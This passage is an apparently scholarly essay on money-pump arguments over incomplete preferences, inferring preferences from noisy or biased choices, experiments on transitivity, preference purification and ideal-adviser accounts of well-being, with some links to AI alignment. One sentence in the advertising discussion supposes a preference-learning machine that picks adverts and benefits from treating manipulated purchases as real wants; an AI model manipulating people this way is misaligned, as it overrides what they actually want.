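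One reader answered with a short proof that an agent who cannot be money-pumped has no circular preferences. The proof assumes completeness, because it requires the agent to put a price on every swap. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that it rules out only circular preferences. Some of the dispute is about wording, since people rarely list every assumption when they describe a theorem in English, but omitting completeness matters because it is the assumption in doubt.

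Gustafsson builds a separate money pump for each axiom rather than relying on a ready-made theorem. For continuity, he finds only something close to a pump: a person who will accept no risk to a finger, however tiny, would pay a fixed sum to remove an arbitrarily small risk. His arguments for transitivity, and for the form of independence that the utility theorem needs, assume completeness. Gustafsson (2016) had already argued in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the pump for transitivity fails if rationality allows gaps in people's preferences, though it works if their preferences are complete but indeterminate. John Broome's view that it is vague which career is better fits more naturally with indeterminacy than with gaps. For anyone who thinks the gaps are real, the case for a utility function depends on finding a pump that works against people who have them.

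### From law to the clarinet and back

Ruth Chang suggested such a money pump in 1997. Suppose a person has a job in law and a preferential gap between it and a clarinet career, meaning that they prefer neither and that adding a dollar or two to either would not change this. An exploiter makes two offers, and the person knows about both in advance.

At the first node (a point where the person has to choose), they can keep the law post or swap it for the clarinet. They don't prefer the law post, so they may swap. At the second node, they can keep the clarinet or pay a dollar to swap it for the law post. They don't prefer the clarinet to the law post minus a dollar, so they may swap again. If they swap both times, they have paid a dollar for a post they could have kept for nothing.

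Someone indifferent between the two careers would not be exploited this way, because they would prefer the clarinet to law with a dollar less and so would refuse the second swap.

Even for the person with a gap, nothing in their preferences requires either swap, so the pump is non-forcing. If they tossed a coin at each node, they would keep the law post half the time, end up with the clarinet a quarter of the time, and lose the dollar only a quarter of the time. The exploiter might also be left having given up the clarinet for the law post and earned nothing, so Gustafsson doesn't consider this a plausible way to exploit anyone. He still thinks that the loss points to something irrational, and he builds a forcing pump out of four offers. Accepting any of them ends the sequence, and refusing all four keeps the law post at no cost:

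1. Pay $1 and keep the law post.
2. Pay $2 and keep the law post.
3. Swap the law post for the clarinet.
4. Swap the law post for the clarinet and pay $1.

The pump relies on a principle of precaution. Roughly, a person should not pass up an option if doing so could leave them with something worse and could not leave them with anything they prefer. They might accept or refuse the fourth offer, so refusing the third could leave them with the clarinet less a dollar, which is worse than the clarinet, and could not leave them with anything they prefer to the clarinet. They would therefore accept the third offer. This makes the second offer a choice between law less $2 and the clarinet, and they could again go either way. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave them with law less $2 and could not leave them with anything they prefer to law less $1, so they would accept the first offer and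 pay.

Gustafsson derives this precaution from his account of the two-offer pump. Accepting both swaps is irrational as a sequence, and he holds that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice, unless the person's preferences or beliefs are already at fault. The second choice can't be the irrational one, because by then the free law post is gone and only the remaining options matter, so it must be the first. Whether the first choice was rational can't depend on what the person does later, so the first swap is irrational even for someone who then keeps the clarinet.

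The last step is hard to accept. A person offered law or the clarinet, with no later offers, may rationally choose the clarinet. But if the exploiter adds a later chance to go back to law for a dollar, choosing the clarinet becomes irrational, even though the person is certain to refuse that chance. Gustafsson understands why this seems puzzling, and attributes the puzzlement to the thought that a person who will follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to abandon it later. That thought conflicts with his principle that only the options still ahead matter, a principle Thornley rejects.

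### Remembering what one turned down

Thornley proposes that people or machines with gaps in their preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down. In the two-offer pump, someone who has swapped law for the clarinet has already turned down the law post when it was free, so they refuse to buy it back for a dollar. In the four-offer pump, someone who refused to pay one dollar won't pay two, and someone who refused the clarinet won't pay a fee to take it. They end up with one career or the other and pay nothing.

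The policy would be unattractive if it sometimes made people act against their own preferences. Thornley sketches a proof that it doesn't, for anyone who knows what offers are coming, can reason backwards and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose they turn down X and go on to a choice between Y and Z. They would have taken X if they preferred it to both Y and Z, so they don't prefer it to both. The policy could make them act against a preference only if it ruled out Y, because they prefer X to Y, and left them with Z, although they prefer Y to Z. By transitivity, they would then prefer X to Z as well, which contradicts their not preferring X to both. Thornley says the proof extends easily to longer sequences.

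Sami Petersen turned a similar idea into a formal rule in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. It builds on *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015), in which Bradley denies that rationality requires completeness and proposes a way to choose without it. Bradley's rule first removes every option that is worse than another available option, then any option the person regards as equal to one already removed. Petersen applies this rule to whole plans and adds that, among the plans still acceptable, the person must pick one that was not worse than another of them at an earlier point. Because this condition only breaks ties, it never requires the person to choose against a preference.

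Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, and opportunistic if it never accepts even a sure loss that its preferences merely permit. An agent with gaps in its preferences is both if it follows the rule and its preferences contain no cycle in which even one preference is strict. The preferences need not be fully transitive. When there is no uncertainty, the agent only needs to look ahead and set out on any plan that the rule allows. This also works when chance plays a part, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Agents who use backward induction don't need that restriction.

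### Whether past offers should matter

Gustafsson replied to Thornley that the policy is not new. His book discusses it as the "Conservative Approach", on which a person sticks to a plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He objects that the policy makes choices depend on offers that are no longer available. At the second node, the person is choosing between the clarinet and law less a dollar, and he argues that the free law post they passed up should not affect that choice. Since the clarinet is not better than law less a dollar, he asks what would be irrational about taking the latter.

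*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* takes the opposite view, that ignoring the rest of the tree amounts to assuming agents have no memory. Gustafsson answers that the person can remember the free post, but that the memory gives them no reason to refuse. He says that disliking being pumped gives them no reason either, since at the second node that would mean caring about a loss already made.

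Gustafsson is right that a person may break the tie either way when they reach that choice. But for the same reason, they do nothing wrong by breaking it in favour of the clarinet. A policy, such as deciding in advance to take the stairs, can be a sensible habit without being a requirement of rationality. Gustafsson also points out that avoiding pumps can't be the only reason to adopt the policy, because a person could avoid them just as well by completing their preferences. But if either method prevents the loss, then avoiding the loss is no reason to choose completeness over the policy either.

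No mind could hold an opinion on every possible pair of lives, but Gustafsson argues that completeness doesn't require this. A calculator works out each sum when needed instead of storing them all, and a preference can likewise be a disposition to rank two options when one compares them. But this doesn't supply a preference between law and the clarinet, where the person has made the comparison and found no ranking.

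Another objection to Thornley and Petersen is that once an agent has started on a plan, it behaves just as if it had complete preferences, so the rule has only moved the point at which they become complete to the first moment. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves that when unexpected options turn up later, the rule may close some gaps in the agent's preferences but can't close all of them.

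Which side is right depends on the purpose. The critics were thinking of machines, and what a machine does after its first choice may be all that matters to someone who has to live with it. But a person choosing a career needs guidance on the first choice, and a ranking that forms only after they enrol at music school can't have guided their decision to enrol.

### Gambles between unranked careers

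Gaps cause a different kind of trouble when the options are gambles. Caspar Hare described the puzzle, known as opaque sweetening, in 2010. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, restate it with a lawyer and a poet, and a clarinettist does equally well. A fair coin decides the person's career, and they choose between two gambles:

| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
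|---|---|---|
| Plain | Law | Clarinet |
| Sweetened | Clarinet + $1 | Law + $1 |

The sweetened gamble seems obviously better, since it adds a dollar to the same even chance of each career, but it is hard to see why the person must prefer it. If the coin lands heads, they will not prefer the clarinet and a dollar to law, and if it lands tails, they will not prefer law and a dollar to the clarinet. So they know in advance that, however the coin lands, they won't prefer what the sweetened gamble gives them.

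Francis and Gustafsson think the person must favour the sweetened gamble. In their view, the person should look past the overall ranking of outcomes to the things they care about, such as fulfilment and money. One gamble gives more fulfilment on heads and the other gives more on tails, by equal amounts, so these differences cancel. The differences in money almost cancel too, but the sweetened gamble pays an extra dollar. Using a set of utility functions in place of a single one gives the same answer, because the sweetened gamble has the higher expected utility on every function in the set.

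The alternative can lead back to circles. Suppose someone prefers one gamble to another whenever it does better in some state of the world and they would not prefer the other's outcome in any state. Francis and Gustafsson apply this rule to three gambles over equally likely states, which in terms of the two careers look like this:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Law + $1 | Clarinet | Law |
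| Second | Law | Law + $1 | Clarinet |
| Third | Clarinet | Law | Law + $1 |

The person prefers the first gamble's outcome to the second's in state 1 and has no preference between their outcomes in the other two states. In the same way, the person prefers the second gamble's outcome to the third's in state 2, and the third's to the first's in state 3. All three gambles offer the same outcomes with the same chances, but the person's preferences among them form a cycle, which leaves the person vulnerable to the forcing pump.

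Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, starts from a milder principle, that one shouldn't prefer one option to another that never does worse than it. He argues that any plausible theory for people with gaps that keeps this principle violates transitivity, and that the resulting pump is more serious than the pump against gaps alone. People with gaps can avoid this without losing money by giving up the principle, as Francis and Gustafsson recommend. Giving it up is still a real drawback, because the principle looks harmless.

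### Rational requirements and predictions about machines

Gustafsson argues that rationality requires the axioms. Many writers on AI safety have used similar arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced machines will satisfy them. But a machine can avoid the pump if its designers build in Thornley's policy or Petersen's rule, whether or not rationality demands it, so the threat of exploitation gives little reason to expect that its preferences will become complete. Gustafsson has asked why the principle about ignoring past offers should be less plausible for machines than for anyone else. Perhaps it is equally plausible as a standard of rationality, but engineers can build machines that violate it.

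Machines might still acquire complete preferences for other reasons. Some of Thornley's critics think that an agent with complete preferences is simpler to build. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points to the data that developers use to align AI with human values. Developers generally ask people which of two answers is better and don't let them say that the two are incomparable. A machine trained on such data could learn a ranking that the people never had, even if no one exploited it.

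### Who meets an exploiter

Gustafsson's argument doesn't depend on how rare exploiters are. He thinks that whether someone is rational can't be a matter of luck, so preferences that would lead to a sure loss in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. But the rarity of exploiters matters a good deal to someone deciding how to live. An exploiter has to know the person's preferences, control all the options and make the offers in the right order. This is hard to do with careers, since nobody can switch from law to music and back for a small fee. Most swindlers rely on knowing something the victim doesn't, and complete preferences don't protect against that.

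Shopping comes closer. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) concerns a measure of how much an arbitrageur could extract from a consumer's inconsistent purchases. In its worked example, a consumer first spends 11 on one basket of goods when a second basket would have cost 8. Later, at new prices, they spend 9 on the second basket when the first would have cost 7. An arbitrageur who could buy the first basket for 7 and the second for 8, and sell them to the consumer for 11 and 9, would pay 15 and receive 20. In practice, few shoppers deal with anyone who can trade against them this way.

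The pattern of a person's inconsistency also affects how exposed they are to exploitation. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports data on choices under uncertainty in which incompleteness and intransitivity appear together. Thornley's proof assumes transitive strict preferences, and Petersen's rule requires that strict preferences not form circles. A person whose preferences have both gaps and circles would need to remove the circles before either defence could protect them, but could leave law and the clarinet unranked.

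## Working out what a person wants from their choices

If a person has an objective, even one with gaps, a director still has to find out what it is. Asking helps, but few people could say how much salary they would give up for an extra hour of music each day. Economists have therefore long preferred to watch what people do, and engineers who want a machine to learn its user's objective often start the same way.

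### Revealed preference and noisy choice

Revealed preference is the practice of inferring what people prefer from what they choose. If a shopper takes pears when apples cost the same, an economist concludes that the shopper likes pears at least as much as apples. From enough consistent choices, the economist can construct a utility function that all of them maximise. The inference assumes that people choose what they want when they can get it, but people sometimes choose by mistake, as when a chess player makes a move that loses the queen through an oversight.

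People also choose differently on different occasions when nothing obvious has changed. The noisy-choice model, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe as the most common model of imperfect choice in machine learning and AI alignment, allows for this. It makes the probability of a choice $c$ proportional to an exponential function of its expected utility:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\big(\beta\,EU(c)\big).$$

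The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks what they prefer. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows they come closer to always choosing the best option. With two options whose outcomes are certain, the formula becomes

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,[U(A)-U(B)]\big)}.$$

Suppose someone drinks tea rather than coffee on 73% of mornings. At least three descriptions of this person fit:

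| Utility of tea minus utility of coffee | $\beta$ | Chance of tea | Description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | Prefers tea, chooses rather carelessly |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | Prefers tea by less, chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1 | 73% | Prefers coffee, tends to choose against it |

The probability depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the difference in utility. That product is 1 in every row, so an observer could never tell the three descriptions apart by watching more mornings.

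Mistaking the careful tea drinker for the careless one is often harmless, because doubling every utility changes no ranking, even of gambles. A director would serve tea in either case. The mistake matters more if $\beta$ varies between kinds of decision. Someone who is careless about breakfast and careful about contracts may care more about tea, which they sometimes fail to choose, than about a contract clause they insist on every time.

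Mistaking the coffee lover for a tea lover is much worse, because the director would then serve the wrong drink every day. Researchers normally exclude this case by assuming that $\beta$ is not negative. This assumption about the person is surely sensible for hot drinks, but the director could not confirm it by watching the person choose, however many mornings it watched.

A positive $\beta$ allows only for random errors, but many human errors follow a pattern. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention framing effects, loss aversion, and anchoring, in which an irrelevant number sways a judgement. If someone eats the biscuits on their desk every afternoon and regrets it every evening, each biscuit still counts as more evidence under the noisy-choice model that they want biscuits. People also make the largest decisions of their lives, such as choosing a career, too rarely to provide percentages to work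 from, so the director would have to extrapolate from smaller decisions.

### Why the simplest explanation does not settle it

When two theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this rule does not work for inferring preferences. This is true even though, when someone chooses tea, liking tea seems a simpler explanation than liking coffee and repeatedly thwarting themselves.

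Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as two parts. The reward function, $R$, scores each action in each situation, much as a utility function scores outcomes. The planner, $p$, turns those scores into behaviour, and includes the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, $p(R)$. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose the observer knows this behaviour perfectly, for every situation the person could face. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because each can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces the same behaviour.

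The measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward together. By this measure, some absurd accounts of a person are about as short as any account can be. In one, the person wants nothing and acts from fixed routine. In another, the person never makes a mistake and wants to do exactly what they do, as with the trivial utility function that fits anyone.

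The sign flip in the tea example also survives a preference for simple explanations. A sensible account might describe someone as wanting money and being overconfident. Adding a minus sign in front of the reward makes the person hate money, and adding another inside the planner makes it pursue the opposite of what the person wants. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is unchanged, and the program is only a few symbols longer. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposites.

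The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has fully defined. They also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the absurd ones, because it must specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. The conjecture is plausible, but the sign flip does not depend on it.

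Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that a director who knows nothing about a person's rationality can't rule out a large loss. Whatever the director does, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

### What an observer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants to win money and has worked out the odds from the cards. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he holds the stronger hand. The two objectives are exact opposites here, yet a rational Alice would call in either case.

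One could look inside Alice to see how she made her decision. If she used a routine that estimated Bob's hand from the cards and called when her chance of winning was high, she would be after the money. If it estimated his hand from his manner and called when her chance was low, she would be after Bob. This might be easy to check in a computer program, provided the programmer's labels mean what they appear to mean. In a brain, one would first have to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents Bob.

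To find out what a human Alice wanted, her friends would watch what she did when she knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this usually works, and they attribute it to assumptions the friends already share about what people tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone could not have supplied them. Asking Alice would also require such assumptions, because her answer is also behaviour, and the listener has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

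Researchers therefore have to choose which assumptions to build in. Some have specified particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the strength of the bias along with the person's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that any list of known biases may omit important ones. Others start with the noisy-choice model and let the planner depart from it to fit the data, or train the planner on tasks where they already know what the person wants. Researchers have also proposed that many biases are sensible ways to save mental effort, which would make them easier to predict. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this approach can recover people's goals, because those goals differ from evolution's and the approach seems to require that they roughly match.

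These assumptions are good enough for many purposes, such as inferring that a person running for a bus wants to catch it. They are less secure where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. Their participants disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. A director who classed those violations as errors would infer different preferences than one who took them at face value, and neither could tell from the choices which inference was right.

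### Gambles that go round in a circle

A director also needs to know how consistent people's choices are, since no utility function fits a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to produce such cycles using five gambles. The riskiest paid \$5.00 with a chance of 7/24, the safest paid \$4.00 with a chance of 11/24, and the other three were equally spaced between them. Students saw the chances only as sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to judge. Tversky expected some of them to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles and the better chance when comparing gambles far apart.

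After a trial session with 18 Harvard undergraduates, Tversky kept the 8 who had shown signs of intransitive choice and had each choose between every pair of gambles 20 times. One student took the bigger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the safest gamble over the riskiest 85% of the time. By Tversky's analysis, five of the eight were significantly intransitive. When he asked one of them whether his way of choosing might produce such choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

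Tversky counted someone as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, show why that can mislead. They imagine a professor who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always meets her student at whichever of two places is nearer. From nearest to furthest, the places are:

| Day | Nearest | Second | Furthest |
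|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over a term, she chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices look circular, although her ranking on any single day is consistent. The circle comes from adding up the days, just as a majority vote can be circular when every voter is consistent.

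Shifting between consistent rankings can explain only so much. If a person always has some strict ranking of the options, then for any three of them

$$P(A \text{ over } B) + P(B \text{ over } C) - P(A \text{ over } C) \le 1.$$

The professor's choices give exactly 1. The figures for Tversky's student with the riskiest, middle and safest gambles give $0.70 + 0.60 - 0.15 = 1.15$, which is over the limit. But Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that his violations were small enough to be due to chance. They found a significant violation in only one of Tversky's eight students. In their own experiment, with 18 students whom they had not preselected, one student violated the limit significantly, and only with gambles for cash.

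The dispute has continued. *Risky decision making* lists the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues among several that failed to reproduce Tversky's pattern. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, covering 116 participants. For the student with the 85% reversal, they found that the evidence favoured an unrestricted model by ten to one over shifting consistent rankings. They found strong support in 35% of participants for models that predict circular preferences by Tversky's majority standard, and in 23% by the stricter limit. The lower figure is stronger evidence of circular preferences because shifting rankings cannot explain it. It is still weak evidence about ordinary life, since Tversky designed the gambles to produce such preferences.

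Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right about most people, a director would have more to do, because someone whose ranking changes from day to day has no single ranking of the options as described. One utility function explains all of the professor's choices once the student knows that she wants a short walk. But he has to discover that she is choosing by distance, and the list of places she chose doesn't include distances.

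### Consistency across a population

*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014), the largest of these studies, tested consistency more generally in an online experiment with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person divided points between two accounts 25 times, with prices that changed each time. The computer then picked one of the two accounts with equal probability, and the points in it determined the payment.

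Some utility function fits all 25 decisions if they satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Roughly, someone who chose one allocation when they could have afforded another must not later choose the other when the original would have been cheaper, and the same goes for longer chains of choices. Choi and colleagues measured how far people fall short by calculating how much every budget would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. For example, the shopper with two baskets whom an arbitrageur could exploit later spent 9 on the second basket when the first cost 7. The contradiction disappears once the later budget is below 7, because the shopper could not then have afforded the first basket. The score is the fraction of the budget that remains, which is 7/9, or about 0.78.

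Choi and colleagues found an average score of 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average for the choices to be consistent. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored somewhat higher. But a high score doesn't guarantee good choices. Someone who always put every point in the same account would score a perfect 1, even though this often means choosing the more expensive account when the cheaper one offers more points at the same odds. When Choi and colleagues also penalised choices like these, the average fell to 0.733.

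Households had 15% to 19% more wealth on average if the person who managed their finances scored one standard deviation higher on consistency in the experiment, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make decisions. However, the study found only a correlation and did not test whether making people more consistent would make them richer.

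Newer evidence casts doubt on whether the ability to choose consistently is general. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares risky choices in an experiment with food purchases in a supermarket and finds no correlation between the consistency scores. Consistency in risky choices may still help with investments, which would fit the Dutch results. But a director could not test someone on gambles and assume that their shopping was equally consistent.

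Charitable giving looks more consistent. In a field experiment, Adena, Huck and Rasul found that a standard model of utility maximisation could account for the behaviour of at least 80% of people. Results like this are encouraging for anyone trying to infer what people want from their choices, but they show only that some utility function fits. Someone who perfectly minimised their own utility would choose just as consistently as someone who maximised it.

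### Choices that change with the framing

The professor could have given a reason for each change in her choices. Framing effects are harder to interpret, because people's choices change with something few would give as a reason. A diner might take the cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and the fruit when the fruit is. These choices reveal conflicting preferences.

Many behavioural economists respond by treating at least one of the choices as a mistake. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges (changes in how options are presented that steer people without forbidding anything), want to make people better off by their own standards. Those standards are closer to the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and complete self-control than to the choices they actually make. Critics call the attempt to reconstruct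 these idealised choices preference purification.

There is a good case for discounting mistakes when working out what people want from their choices. Someone who takes out a loan that is worse on every term than another on offer has made a mistake, whatever they want the money for. Someone who buys a dish because they misread the menu would agree that they had made one too. It would be unreasonable to count such choices as evidence of what people want, and a friend who ignored such mistakes would be a bad friend. A cafeteria also has to put something at the front of the counter, so the manager influences what diners choose whether or not he asks what they really want.

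Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reply that the method implicitly treats each person as a rational agent with stable preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts what the agent does. They call this inner agent the Econ in the title of their answer to the philosopher Daniel Hausman, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016). They consider the picture psychologically and philosophically problematic, and would rather have policy help people to choose than satisfy preferences that economists have reconstructed.

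The diner example supports this objection. Suppose the diner knows the ingredients, is not on a diet and wants whatever they see first. With more attention they might notice this effect, and with better reasoning they could work out its consequences, but neither would settle whether they should want cake or fruit. Removing errors reveals a ranking only if the person already had one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly hold that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which suggests that for many choices there may be no finished ranking to uncover.

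Preference purification may not require an inner agent, though. In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. On a structural account, an economist can use coherence as a standard for correcting a person's preferences without supposing that the person has a perfect reasoner inside them.

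This answers the objection about psychology, but it doesn't always yield a preference. The diner could become coherent by always taking the cake or always taking the fruit. If they have been trying for months to eat less sugar, their other attitudes favour the fruit, and purification gives a sensible answer. If nothing else they care about bears on the choice, the economist has to pick one. The same difficulty arose with law and the clarinet, where several utility functions fit a person's values equally well. Infante and colleagues are therefore right about cases where the person has no underlying ranking, while Thaler and Sunstein have a strong case when it comes to bad loans and misread menus.

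Purifying a preference also requires a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, because somebody has to decide which influences on a choice are distortions. They discuss manipulative advertising. A machine that learned preferences from purchases might infer either that people love the products in the adverts that worked best on them, or that those adverts overrode what people want. Purchases alone fit both conclusions, and a machine that also chose the adverts could benefit from the first.

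Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting people in situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. This definition covers manipulative adverts, but it has no neutral starting point. A machine that left an imperfect person alone when it could have made them perfectly rational would also count as overriding their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their framework does not yet capture self-determination, so it attaches no value to people making their own choices.

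## What a fully informed adviser would tell you to do

Thaler and Sunstein measured people's mistakes against the choices they would make with complete information and self-control. Moral philosophers use a more ambitious version of this idea to explain what makes something good for a person. On their view, a person's good is whatever an ideal adviser would recommend, where the adviser is an imagined version of that person who is fully informed and reasons without error. If such an adviser were possible, it could give a director both an objective and a standpoint for judging a whole life, and both would still be the person's own.

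### From informed wants to advice

On the simplest desire-based view of a person's good, whatever they want is good for them. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, points out that someone may want a strong drug because they don't know its long-term effects. Henry Sidgwick had considered an answer in 1874, that a person's good is what they would desire now if they accurately foresaw the consequences of everything they could do. Richard Brandt defended a view of this kind in 1979. Information can add desires as well as remove them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tasted it.

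Defining a person's good as whatever their fully informed self would want for itself creates a problem, which crazy88 and a co-author illustrate on the forum LessWrong. Someone who wants to see a film this evening would benefit from looking up when it starts. Their informed self already knows the starting time, so it has no desire to look it up. By this definition, checking the time would do the film-goer no good. The remedy is to ask what the informed self would want the uninformed one to do, which in this case is to check.

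Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what that person would want himself to want if he considered his present situation while "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances" and free of errors in reasoning. This informed self acts as an adviser who can allow for the differences between himself and the person he advises. An adviser who has tasted every wine may want an expensive bottle for himself, yet see that the money would be wasted on someone with an untrained palate.

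Shemmer thinks this version leaves out the standard that the adviser should use. The film-goer's adviser is trying to help, but a fully informed adviser need not be kind. One who wanted leisure for himself and hard work for his actual self might enjoy watching his actual self suffer. Stipulating that the adviser is benevolent would be circular, because being benevolent means aiming at someone's well-being, which is what the theory was supposed to define.

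Shemmer instead requires that the adviser could justify the advice, at least to someone the person being advised has good reason to trust. Suppose the adviser, knowing all the facts, converts to a religion that the facts permit but do not require. He wants his actual self to convert too, but has no argument that should persuade him, so Shemmer's requirement rules out recommending it. Shemmer argues that this is the only coherent reading of Railton's view, but that it still does not match what people ordinarily mean by well-being.

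A director doesn't need a definition and could tolerate some circularity. It could specify that the adviser be helpful, but it would then have to decide what counts as help, which is the question it wanted the adviser to answer.

### Why informed desires should count for more

David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who bases a person's good on desires should prefer imaginary desires to real ones. People put fresh batteries in a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, the watch would always be right and there would be no reason to fix it. Enoch argued that, similarly, correcting desires makes sense if they track some independent fact about what is good, but not if the desires themselves make things good.

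Sobel replies that the corrections concern what the options are like, which doesn't depend on anyone's desires. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a careful tester would have them cleanse their palate between flavours and vary the order. The tester can do this without any view about which flavour the person ought to prefer. In Sobel's view, a desire based on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing. For example, a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have.

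This is a good answer to Enoch, but it makes the theory very demanding. An adviser on ice cream needs only a spoonful of each flavour, but an adviser on marriages and careers needs what Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of every life the person could lead. Sobel himself had argued fifteen years earlier that nobody could have such a forecast.

### Living every life in order to compare them

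Sobel (1994) concluded in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach was unworkable, and crazy88 and the co-author set out four of his objections. The first is that there are too many voices, because people's outlooks change as they age. The informed version of someone at 20 may give different advice from the informed version at 60. Picking one age seems arbitrary. Combining the advice from different ages requires weighing one adviser's verdict against another's, which is as hard as comparing one person's gain with someone else's. Nobody has shown that full information would make the advisers agree, though it might.

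The next two objections concern how a single adviser could learn enough. Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can make a person unable to judge another accurately. He gives the example of someone who could have had their first kiss with any of several people. After kissing one of them, that person can't learn what a first kiss with any of the others would have been like. So an adviser who lived the possible lives one after another would misjudge the later ones.

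The most promising alternative is amnesia. The adviser lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel's second objection is that remembering a life is different from living it. Someone who suddenly recalled thirty quiet years in a monastery, along with thirty years in nightclubs, might find the monastery dull even though it never seemed dull at the time. His third objection is that recovering so many lives at once might drive the adviser mad. Stipulating that the adviser stays sane might not help, because a mind that could survive this might be too unlike the person's own to set the standard for their good.

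Sobel's fourth objection is that the adviser might decide the person would be better off dead. After experiencing a kind of perfection, it might see an ordinary life the way most of us would see the prospect of living with severe brain damage. The advice could be right, since death is sometimes good for someone, but the adviser might be reacting to the contrast with its own condition instead of to how good the person's life is.

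*Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong reconstruction of Sobel's argument, dismisses the worries about madness and contempt as anthropomorphism, because an ideal judge need not have human weaknesses. That is a fair point, but the adviser's preferences were supposed to matter because they were the person's own, and each weakness we remove makes them less that person's.

Connie Rosati raised a related difficulty in her 1995 article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. Norlin's (1995) review divides it into two arguments. The first is that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, an adviser to someone who freely points out their friends' faults must be able to empathise with the friends to understand how much this hurts. If the person being advised has no empathy, they may not care what the adviser wants, just as someone who hates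 chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie merely because an imaginary chocolate-loving self wants them to.

Rosati's second argument is that no such adviser could exist. Choosing liquorice ice cream over peach does not change a person's tastes, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means either developing certain sensibilities or stifling them. Fully appreciating each life takes a different sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change so completely between them that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

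In a later article, Sobel answers the worry about alien concerns. He says it would be odd to refuse to ask local people about restaurants on the grounds that their answers would produce desires that felt foreign. The argument works for restaurants because the diner's own tastes determine whether the advice was good. It is less convincing for the person without empathy, whose adviser has different tastes as well as more information.

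Norlin doubts that Rosati has proved the adviser impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to an adviser who knows everything about the options. They might not apply to one who knew everything the person was capable of knowing. This is probably the most useful repair, although such an adviser could not claim to have compared every possible life.

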